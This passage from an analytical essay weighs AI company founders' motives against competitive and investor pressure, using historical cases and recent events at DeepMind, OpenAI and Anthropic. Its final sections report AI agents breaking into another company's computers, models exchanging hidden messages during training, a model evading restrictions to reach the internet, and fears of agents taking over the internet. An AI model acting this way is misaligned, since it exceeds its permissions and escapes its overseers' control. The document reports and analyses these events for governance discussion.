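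*Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives other examples of inventors harmed by their own work. The rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his engines exploded, and his apprentice then developed better precautions. Thomas Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. These cases show that personal danger does not always make inventors careful, but they can't show how often it does, because the list includes only disasters.

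The leaders of AI companies may not hold back even though the disaster they warn about would kill them too. In Tan's model, the fear of disaster cancels out because a rival would share it. Elon Musk gave another reason in June 2025, when he said he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would probably be good for humanity, but even if it wasn't, he would "like to be alive to see it happen". A founder who feels this way may accept the danger out of curiosity and expose everyone else to it.

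### How far small ventures can inform judgement of large ones

Rush's conduct at OceanGate shows that founders can be careless even when their own lives are at stake, and Bankman-Fried's at FTX shows that someone who gives money away can still be untrustworthy with other people's. But two disasters aren't enough to estimate how often either safeguard fails.

OceanGate also shows why it is hard to identify a cause from one disaster. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that Canada's transport ministry did not oversee the Titan, and that this increased the danger. Yet it is relatively common for vessels in Canada to receive no oversight, and very few of them implode. Weak oversight probably let Rush's decisions go uncorrected but did not cause them.

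A founder who punishes bad news will probably hear less of it, whether the company builds submersibles or AI. Larger companies have more specialists and more outsiders watching them, so one person should find it harder to suppress every warning. But they may also have more money at stake, and their leaders can be further from the engineers who notice a problem.

AI founders also have less evidence than Rush did for judging warnings. Engineers had long experience of deep-diving vessels and could compare the Titan with them, so Rush had little excuse for ignoring warnings about it. Nobody has built an AI more capable than humans at everything, and well-informed people disagree about how dangerous it would be. An AI founder who dismisses a warning may therefore be making an honest mistake, whereas Rush was negligent. A board or a court may also find it harder to tell whether an AI founder has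 been negligent.

When a small venture fails, there are also people left to correct the mistake. Investigators recovered the Titan's wreckage and explained what had gone wrong, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators recovered enough money to promise most customers at least the dollar value of their accounts on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. A founder whose project could kill everyone can't count on anyone being left to investigate or repay losses, so the checks have to work before the project goes ahead.

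## What competition, investors and boards do to founders' motives

Stockton Rush controlled OceanGate, and nobody there could stop him. The founders of the largest AI companies have rivals who might overtake them, investors whose money they need, and boards that can in principle dismiss them. These pressures could change founders' motives or lead them to act against those motives. They could also restrain a founder who wants to do something dangerous.

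### The case that founders hardly matter

On the structural view, the risks AI companies take depend mostly on competition and the need for capital, and very little on founders' intentions. Training a leading AI model costs so much that a founder who spends heavily on making it safer has less to spend on making it more capable. Customers then go elsewhere, investors put less into the next model, and researchers leave for companies with more computing power. Within a few years the founder changes course, is replaced by someone willing to do so, or is left running a company that no longer matters in the industry.

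This can happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten laboratories start with equal budgets, and each dollar they spend on products brings in two dollars the next year. Five spend everything on products, while the other five put a fifth of their budgets into safety work that customers don't notice. After five years, the first group's budgets have grown 32-fold and the second group's about 10-fold. Someone who looked only at the leading companies would see that they spend nothing on safety work, and might wrongly conclude that success had corrupted the people running them.

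Investors add to the pressure because they can spread their risks. Suppose a company can choose a safe plan that makes it worth 1.5 times as much, or a gamble with a 10% chance of making it worth 20 times as much and a 90% chance of ruining it. An investor with stakes in a hundred such companies can expect to double their money if all of them gamble. A founder who owns only one company would probably lose everything by gambling, so investors may have to persuade them to do it.

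The leaders of AI companies often say that competition limits what they can do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, called them "well-meaning business leaders who are trapped in this race to the bottom" in Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The article also reports that OpenAI set its latest model to work on a famous mathematical problem after seeing rumours that Anthropic had solved one. In the summer of 2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote that there should ultimately be a global body able to help slow AI down. OpenAI announced the same day that it had filed paperwork to go public.

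### The marks that founders leave

Research on organisations suggests that founders' early choices can persist despite market pressure. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations tend to keep features from the period when they were founded. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton later studied nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley and found that a founder's original idea of how to manage employees helped predict how many managers and administrators the company had years later.

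That research measured management, not danger. But companies that compete for the same customers have also made different choices about risk, which would be surprising if the market alone determined those choices. Anthropic lost government business because it refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and no competitor forced it to refuse. Its 2023 safety policy was the first of its kind. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI.

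The structural view also assumes that somebody can replace a founder who won't race. Investors could not easily replace Anthropic's founders, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed most of the company's directors. Rivals can still overtake the company, though, so this arrangement protects its founders from impatient investors better than it protects them from competitive pressure to move fast.

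### What the theories predict

*Agency theory* assumes that managers will put their own interests first when these conflict with the owners'. Owners can limit the damage by tying pay to results and appointing an independent board to watch the managers. The theory predicts that founders will behave worse when nobody can observe or dismiss them.

*Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997), by James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson, argues instead that some managers are stewards, who get more satisfaction from the organisation's success than from personal gain. Close supervision frustrates stewards and may teach them to behave selfishly, so they do better with more freedom. But a selfish manager will exploit owners who trust them. The best arrangement therefore depends on the kind of manager, which the owners may not know.

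AI founders usually present themselves as stewards, but both theories are about serving an organisation or its owners rather than the public. A founder could be devoted to a company, or do exactly what its shareholders want, and still endanger people who own no part of it.

James March and Zur Shapira, in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), drew on interviews and surveys of executives to examine how managers think about risk. They found that managers pay a lot of attention to targets and little to exact probabilities. Managers tend to take more risk when they are below a target and less when safely above it.

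A founder with a target of 100, for example, might choose between a safe plan worth 50 and a gamble with a 30% chance of 120 and a 70% chance of nothing. The gamble is worth only 36 on average, but it is the only way to reach the target. If the target were 40, the safe plan would reach it and the founder would have no reason to gamble. March and Shapira added that managers who fear ruin may think only about survival and become cautious. A founder who has fallen behind a rival but has plenty of cash is therefore more likely to gamble than one who is about to run out.

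Noam Wasserman, who described founders' choice between being rich and being king, studied 212 American start-ups. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old, and fewer than a quarter led it when it went public. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he examined 6,130 start-ups and found that keeping either the chief executive's job or control of the board went with a valuation 17% to 22% lower. Keeping both would therefore go with a valuation roughly a third lower.

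Founder control may not have caused the whole difference, since investors have less reason to replace the founder of a company that isn't worth much. If control did cause much of the difference, founders who need a lot of money will find it expensive to keep the power to stop.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a slower process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle's design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rubber rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers studied the damage and decided the safety margin was sufficient, and the shuttle kept flying. When later flights damaged the rings more, engineers judged this against the damage they had already accepted. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, the booster manufacturer's engineers advised against launching because the cold weather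 would stiffen the rings. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers withdrew the advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. When people repeatedly tolerate a fault and nothing terrible happens, they come to regard it as normal. In her account, NASA's managers followed the rules, but years of pressure to keep flying had led them to see the risk as acceptable. She rejected the idea that they had knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. The risk was easy to misjudge because the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. But if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, 24 flights in a row would still succeed 38% of the time.

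March and Shapira's findings suggest that a founder who gambles while behind will become more careful once ahead. Vaughan's theory gives no reason to expect this change in people who have come to see a danger as normal, because they don't think there is anything to correct.

### Three explanations for a compromise

A founder may give up a safeguard for at least three reasons. The founder may no longer want what the safeguard protected, may still want it but give in to pressure, or may believe that the compromise serves the original mission. The announcement can be the same in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

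| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The founder's motives changed | The founder's private statements change too, and the founder doesn't try to restore the safeguard when the pressure eases |
| Incentives overrode the founder's motives | The founder objects in private, or somebody else makes the decision, and the founder tries to restore the safeguard when it becomes affordable |
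| The founder judged that the compromise served the mission | The founder gave the same reason before the pressure began, named conditions for reversing the decision, and keeps to them when it is costly |

A founder may also fit more than one row. One who is under pressure has a motive to conclude that giving in serves the mission, and may sincerely believe it.

### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

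Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* recounts that Demis Hassabis hesitated on stage at a conference in August 2010 before naming his goal, artificial general intelligence. Less than four years later, he sold the company to Google. He and his co-founders made the sale conditional on an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on its military use. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the board met only once, at Musk's company SpaceX. Musk was a member of the board, and by the end of 2015 he had helped to start OpenAI.

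In 2015 Google reorganised under a parent company, Alphabet, and DeepMind's founders began negotiating for more independence. Among other things, they sought a legal structure like those non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Hassabis had told his staff a few weeks earlier, and had said that a board consisting mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of their work.

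The talks probably failed because DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Google had no obvious reason to keep paying for research it would no longer control, especially when AI was becoming central to its own products. Hassabis had sold the company before securing its independence, so he could not refuse to continue without it. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he also secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind. Large trading profits might have made DeepMind less dependent on Google. But TBPN Digest describes his aim as beating Jim Simons, a mathematician who became one of the world's most successful investors, so rivalry or curiosity may explain the fund better.

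When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google fell behind in a field it had expected to lead. It had a similar chatbot but had been slow to release it, partly because it feared that the chatbot's mistakes would damage its reputation. Within months it released a chatbot and put its two AI laboratories under Hassabis. TBPN Digest reports that he brought in "strike teams", a method he had learned in the video game industry, and moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals. March and Shapira would predict this shift from caution to speed in a company that had dropped below its target.

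In February 2025 Google also withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, in which they cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

In the failed negotiations, incentives seem to have overridden a motive that had not changed. Hassabis and his co-founders sought independence for years, though they risked annoying Google, which paid for their research. The decision on weapons is harder to explain, because Hassabis had insisted on a ban when he sold DeepMind. He may have come to think that a ban would help authoritarian countries, or a decade inside Google may have changed what he wanted.

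Google depends on him much more than it did in 2021, so if only a lack of bargaining power stopped him from getting independent oversight, he will probably ask for it again. If he doesn't, he may have stopped wanting it or concluded that oversight boards don't work. In 2025 he said that society needs to think about what bodies should govern AI, which suggests that he still wants some kind of oversight. Private messages from between the failed talks and Google's recovery would be better evidence, because he would have written them before he knew that staying inside Google would work out well for him.

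### OpenAI's non-profit board

By 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then purely a non-profit, had concluded that they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In 2019 they created a company, controlled by the non-profit's board, that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the non-profit would get anything above that. The board's duty was to the mission, even if investors lost everything.

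Altman told Bloomberg in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. On 17 November, four of its six directors did so, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had fired Altman. Altman returned within five days, and three of those four directors left the board.

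The structural view predicts that investors will replace a founder who obstructs them. In Altman's case, the investors and employees supported the founder, and directors lost their seats instead. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep the company together without him. Agency theory depends on the board being able to make a credible threat of dismissal, which it cannot do if the staff will follow the chief executive to a richer company.

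The dispute over Altman's dismissal was about more than safety and money. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board concluded that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The employees also had mixed motives. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but the board had also given them very little explanation for the dismissal, and some may have thought that the company's collapse would harm its mission.

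In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would have taken control away from the non-profit. It abandoned that part of the plan five months later, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed in October 2025 removed the limit on investors' returns, but the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27%.

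Investors have since put in much more. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank provided $110 billion of it. Amazon and Nvidia also sell OpenAI computing power and chips, so they have another reason to want it to keep building larger models.

Musk's lawsuit might have reversed the restructuring. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He asked the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company. Michigan Public reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could also have had to give the non-profit up to $150 billion.

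On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, saying there was substantial evidence for it. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the finding was one of fact. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) points out that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. The outcome therefore protects the new structure from its most serious legal threat but does not show that Altman was right to adopt it.

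The evidence favours the third explanation for taking investors' money, which is that the founders thought it would serve the mission. They discussed the cost of hardware in private in 2017, long before the company was worth a fortune, and Musk himself wanted a for-profit company. But the need to buy chips doesn't explain every later change. It gave Altman much more reason to offer investors better returns than to want a board that would not dismiss him.

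He may have thought that the old directors were incompetent and still believed that a board should be able to fire him. If so, he should accept it when the new board overrules him on something he cares about. Minutes showing that the directors delayed a profitable release against his wishes would be good evidence that he still wants the oversight he praised in 2023. If the directors have never disagreed with him on anything important, either they have had no reason to or they don't restrain him.

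### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Anthropic's founders tried to avoid OpenAI's problem by giving an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a say in who sits on the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the directors they have appointed now form a majority of the board, according to Anthropic. Unlike shareholders, trustees don't get richer when the company releases a model early, but a trustee who might want a job there has a reason not to antagonise it. Anthropic announced that Tino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, had left the Trust to work for the company. Nothing suggests that he had been too lenient as a trustee.

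Anthropic's limits on dangerous models came from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document first published in September 2023. It set capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help people make biological weapons, and required particular safeguards at each one. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause. Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

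On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and its reasons for going ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay a "highly capable" model for safety in two situations. Such a model could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it can too.

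The company's main reason is a version of the replacement argument. It says that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds that some of the protections it might need at higher levels could be impossible for one company to achieve. Tests were also less conclusive than it expected. In May 2025 it introduced stronger safeguards against biological weapons because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later it still could not show that the risk was high, so it doubted that a pause would persuade governments or other companies to act.

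Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gives a more revealing reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says that admitting a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop, which would have been extremely damaging. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements.

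This suggests that incentives can affect how much danger a company sees as well as how much it accepts. The old policy was supposed to limit the risk Anthropic would take, but it did so by imposing a heavy penalty if the company found that a model had crossed the threshold. Removing the penalty is one way to make the assessments more honest. Another would have been to keep it and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund note that the new policy requires independent review only under narrow conditions, so Anthropic will mostly be reviewing its own work. Anthropic defends this by saying that no well-established organisations yet exist to do such reviews more widely.

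Karnofsky also disagrees with the policy's description of the race as a collective action problem, in which each company would slow down if it could rely on the others to do the same. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors will rarely apply, since it requires all competitors to be careful.

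Critics object to the broken promise more than to the reasoning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying he should hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for changes, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

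Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest policy to one it would abandon when the time came. But they point out that a company that blames a collective action problem should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on what rivals do, such as a minimum level of staffing for safety work. They also worry that companies that copied the original policy may now back away from it too.

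The retreat could be an example of Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. The changelog in Anthropic's policy records earlier changes, each with a technical reason. In October 2024 the company doubled the maximum time between comprehensive tests from three months to six. It also decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more testing rather than automatically require stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. On 14 May it stopped requiring its next security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released the first model covered by that standard. An essay published that day, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of weakening its promises.

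But the comparison with Challenger is only partly convincing. NASA's engineers didn't think they were lowering their standards, whereas Karnofsky had been openly arguing for about a year that the commitment should be removed. Anthropic also published its changes, and in May 2025 it tightened its safeguards when it was unsure how dangerous its models were. Removing the commitment was a deliberate decision, though the earlier steps may have made it easier.

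Anthropic's leaders probably made that decision because they thought it would serve the mission, and competition had probably made them readier to think so. The non-profit METR, working with Karnofsky, had suggested in 2023 that such policies should let careful companies continue if others rushed ahead. This reason therefore existed before competition became so intense, but Anthropic widened its scope over time. Williams and Freund report that the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The third removed the commitment to pause. A founder might make these changes as rivals caught up whether their judgement had stayed the same or they were gradually giving way to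 competitive pressure.

The timing fits both accounts. Anthropic filed confidential paperwork for its share sale in June 2026, less than four months after dropping a commitment that could have stopped it from training new models. Investors would presumably have disliked that commitment. But in the month it dropped the commitment, Anthropic also accepted a costly dispute with the Pentagon, so its leaders were not giving in to every commercial pressure.

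The new policy offers a way to tell the two accounts apart, because it commits Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead and leaves Anthropic to decide whether it has one. If its leaders mean what they say, they should sometimes admit to being ahead and accept the delay, but if they are giving in to commercial pressure, they will keep finding that a rival is too close. Outsiders can check this by comparing what Anthropic tells customers and investors about its lead with what it says in its risk reports. Anthropic would find it hard to defend claiming a large lead when it sells its products and a narrow one when it explains why it can't wait.

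## When a sense of responsibility leads people to stop

A sense of responsibility has sometimes led people to stop building something dangerous, or to try to restrain others. Some left a project, while others stayed and argued against it. A few paused their own work while rivals carried on, or persuaded the rivals to pause too. We can learn more about founders from pauses than from resignations, because a founder can stop a project and those who leave or argue seldom can. Resigning is still often a greater personal sacrifice.

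### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that fission might make a bomb possible. His first reflex, he later said, was to put the idea out of his mind, "like a person trying to ignore the first symptoms of a fatal disease" (quoted in The Independent). He then found a reason to work on it. In a memoir passage reproduced in Miller (2005), he explains that the Allies needed a bomb so they could threaten to retaliate if Germany used one. He did not envisage using it, even against Germany.

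This reason would no longer hold if Germany had no bomb to deter. Rotblat joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944, and that March he heard General Groves say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. This shocked him, but he stayed for another nine months because, as he later explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not be sure the Germans would not find a shortcut. When he learned in late 1944 that they had given up long before, he resigned and returned to England.

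Leaving was unpleasant and risky for Rotblat. *Rotblat* (2009), a post on a blog about the history of the anti-nuclear movement he helped to found, recounts that he was accused of spying, that his belongings disappeared on the train home, and that he was not free to tell his colleagues why he was going. He had to tell them instead that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. The worry was real, so conscience may not have been his only reason for leaving. His wife died in the Holocaust. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

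Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project made no difference to the bomb's development. He was one scientist among thousands, and secrecy prevented his example from influencing anyone else. Most of his colleagues had started from the same reasoning, according to *The Early Days of Pugwash* (Rotblat, 2001), and many also knew by the end of 1944 that Germany was no longer a threat.

*Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) gives several reasons why other scientists stayed. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that, together, these groups were a minority, and that most scientists were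 content to let other people decide how their work was used.

This is Rotblat's own impression, published forty years later, and the comparison flatters him. But it agrees with what Oppenheimer said about his own curiosity. Rotblat seems to have felt no more responsible than Szilard did, but he treated his original reason for joining as a condition for staying, and left when it no longer held.

### Advice that the government rejected

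Szilard stayed in the project and tried to change what the government did with the bomb. In June 1945 he and six other scientists in Chicago signed the report of a committee appointed by Compton and led by the physicist James Franck. They warned that the United States could not keep its discoveries secret for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would start a nuclear arms race. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries.

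Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four days later Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, who were advising the government, wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Compton had listened to the dissenters but advised against their position. On 21 June the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed its support for using the bomb.

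In July Szilard wrote a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists in Chicago signed it. Edward Teller was willing to circulate it at Los Alamos until Oppenheimer told him that scientists should leave the matter to the politicians. The petition never reached Truman, and Groves looked for evidence to charge Szilard under the Espionage Act.

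The Chicago laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists. Only 15% wanted the military to use the bomb in the way most likely to bring about surrender. The most popular option, chosen by 46%, was to give a military demonstration in Japan, then use the bomb fully if Japan still refused to surrender. It isn't clear what they meant by a "military demonstration", which could have been the bombing of an empty bay or of a city. Still, the poll shows that many of the builders wanted more restraint than the government did. But neither the petition nor the Franck Report asked anyone to stop making bombs.

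In 1949, two months after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, had to advise on whether the United States should develop the hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. All eight members present opposed it. Six said the United States should never produce such a weapon, because its power to kill civilians had no limit. Fermi and Rabi wanted the President first to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test if another country broke the pledge.

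The six who wanted to renounce the hydrogen bomb outright argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to deter its use. Their position therefore did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union. Few AI founders have tried answering the replacement argument this way. Even if a rival will certainly build something, abstaining may be safe as long as the rival's version gives it no decisive advantage.

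Truman was not persuaded. On 31 January 1950 he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon. When they said yes, he replied, according to one participant, that the United States had no choice. The committee members had the best technical information available but no power to decide. Their opposition later contributed to Oppenheimer losing his security clearance.

### Biologists pause their own experiments

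The biochemist Paul Berg had the power to stop his own experiment. In 1971 he was planning to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to DNA that could carry it into a strain of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When his Stanford student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course, the cancer researcher Robert Pollack called Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread the tumour genes to people.

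Berg was annoyed at first, but when he asked other scientists, he found that he could not convince them or himself that the risk was zero. He postponed putting the DNA into bacteria but went on joining the molecules in test tubes. That work won him a share of a Nobel Prize in 1980, so postponing the experiment did little harm to his career.

It also did not stop anyone else. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had found an easier way to put recombined DNA into bacteria, and other laboratories were asking for their materials. Scientists who heard about the work that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study its dangers. Berg chaired the resulting committee, and in July 1974 he and ten others published a letter calling on scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The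 other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, into bacteria. Boyer and Cohen both signed the letter, although they had as much to lose from a pause as anyone.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for potentially more dangerous experiments. The most hazardous experiments would remain off limits, while others would require sealed laboratories or bacteria weakened so that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of the research, turned these principles into rules in June 1976. It relaxed the rules over the following years as experience suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared.

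The biologists acted before anyone had been hurt, but a sense of responsibility was not their only motive. Many hoped to avoid harsher laws by regulating themselves. On the last evening at Asilomar, lawyers warned them that they could be liable if somebody in their laboratories fell ill. This seems to have made several participants more willing to accept strict rules.

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy, and that they alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had invited the participants and limited the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings, which people outside the laboratories might have thought more important. By contrast, James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that the pause had exaggerated the danger.

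Kennedy's criticism holds even if Watson was right, because a cautious decision can be as undemocratic as a reckless one. The public had some say later. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a panel of residents, none of whom worked in the field, studied it. After months of hearings the panel let the research go ahead with a few extra conditions. This undermines the argument that the subject was too technical for anyone but biologists to decide on.

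Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists of the 1970s could speak freely because most of them worked for public institutions. He doubted that the same approach would work where companies and money were involved.

### The alarm over AI in 2026

According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026. They asked the American government to prepare to slow down the use of AI to develop further AI, through agreements with other countries. Like Szilard's petition, the letter came from people inside the project who could not decide the matter themselves, but this one was public.

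That month, during a test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act without step-by-step instructions) broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then discovered that for months its models had been able to exchange messages during training. According to thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, this greatly alarmed many people who had been debating when a slowdown would be prudent. In August OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. On 3 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, though it admitted at the launch that it was finding such systems harder to control.

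Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic five days later. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so his decision may have cost him a lot of money. Joe Benton, another researcher there, also quit, and told Reuters, in the account published by the Cyprus Mail, that nobody could oversee the models at the scale the company was training them. Neither could stop the training by leaving, but unlike Rotblat, they were free to explain why they left, and Coxon's posts reached a very large audience.

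In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for having become more worried. AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued their goals with what he saw as fanatical devotion. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong.

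Amodei proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Outside evaluators may make a slowdown easier to verify, but their presence does not slow development. Amodei also wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. The September promise was therefore much smaller than headlines about companies hitting the brakes suggested.

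The other leaders responded to the call, and the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Sam Altman had told his staff shortly beforehand that OpenAI might join a voluntary pause if its rivals did too. He now agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators as well. Demis Hassabis also supported outside access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk backed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, and suggested that companies could instead hold back what they had developed. Mark Zuckerberg wanted each laboratory to set its own pace.

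President Trump called the alarm a hoax and said any slowdown would only help China. Chinese state media accused Amodei of using Cold War tactics to protect American dominance. Yet on 29 September the White House reached a voluntary accord with six technology companies that recommended outside checks on AI developers. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

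### What the companies have done since

On 20 September an OpenAI model evaded its restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, then resumed on 1 October after a security review. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* takes the length of the pause from the company's own statement. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests. OpenAI made both decisions itself and also judged when training was safe enough to resume.

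Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In October, Anthropic kept its September promise by giving six METR employees company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks and incidents. It can remove narrowly defined details, but METR can publicly dispute the removals. This arrangement is stronger than Anthropic seems to have wanted at first, since Reuters had reported that both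 Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over publication. But the companies still choose their evaluators, and METR can't stop a model.

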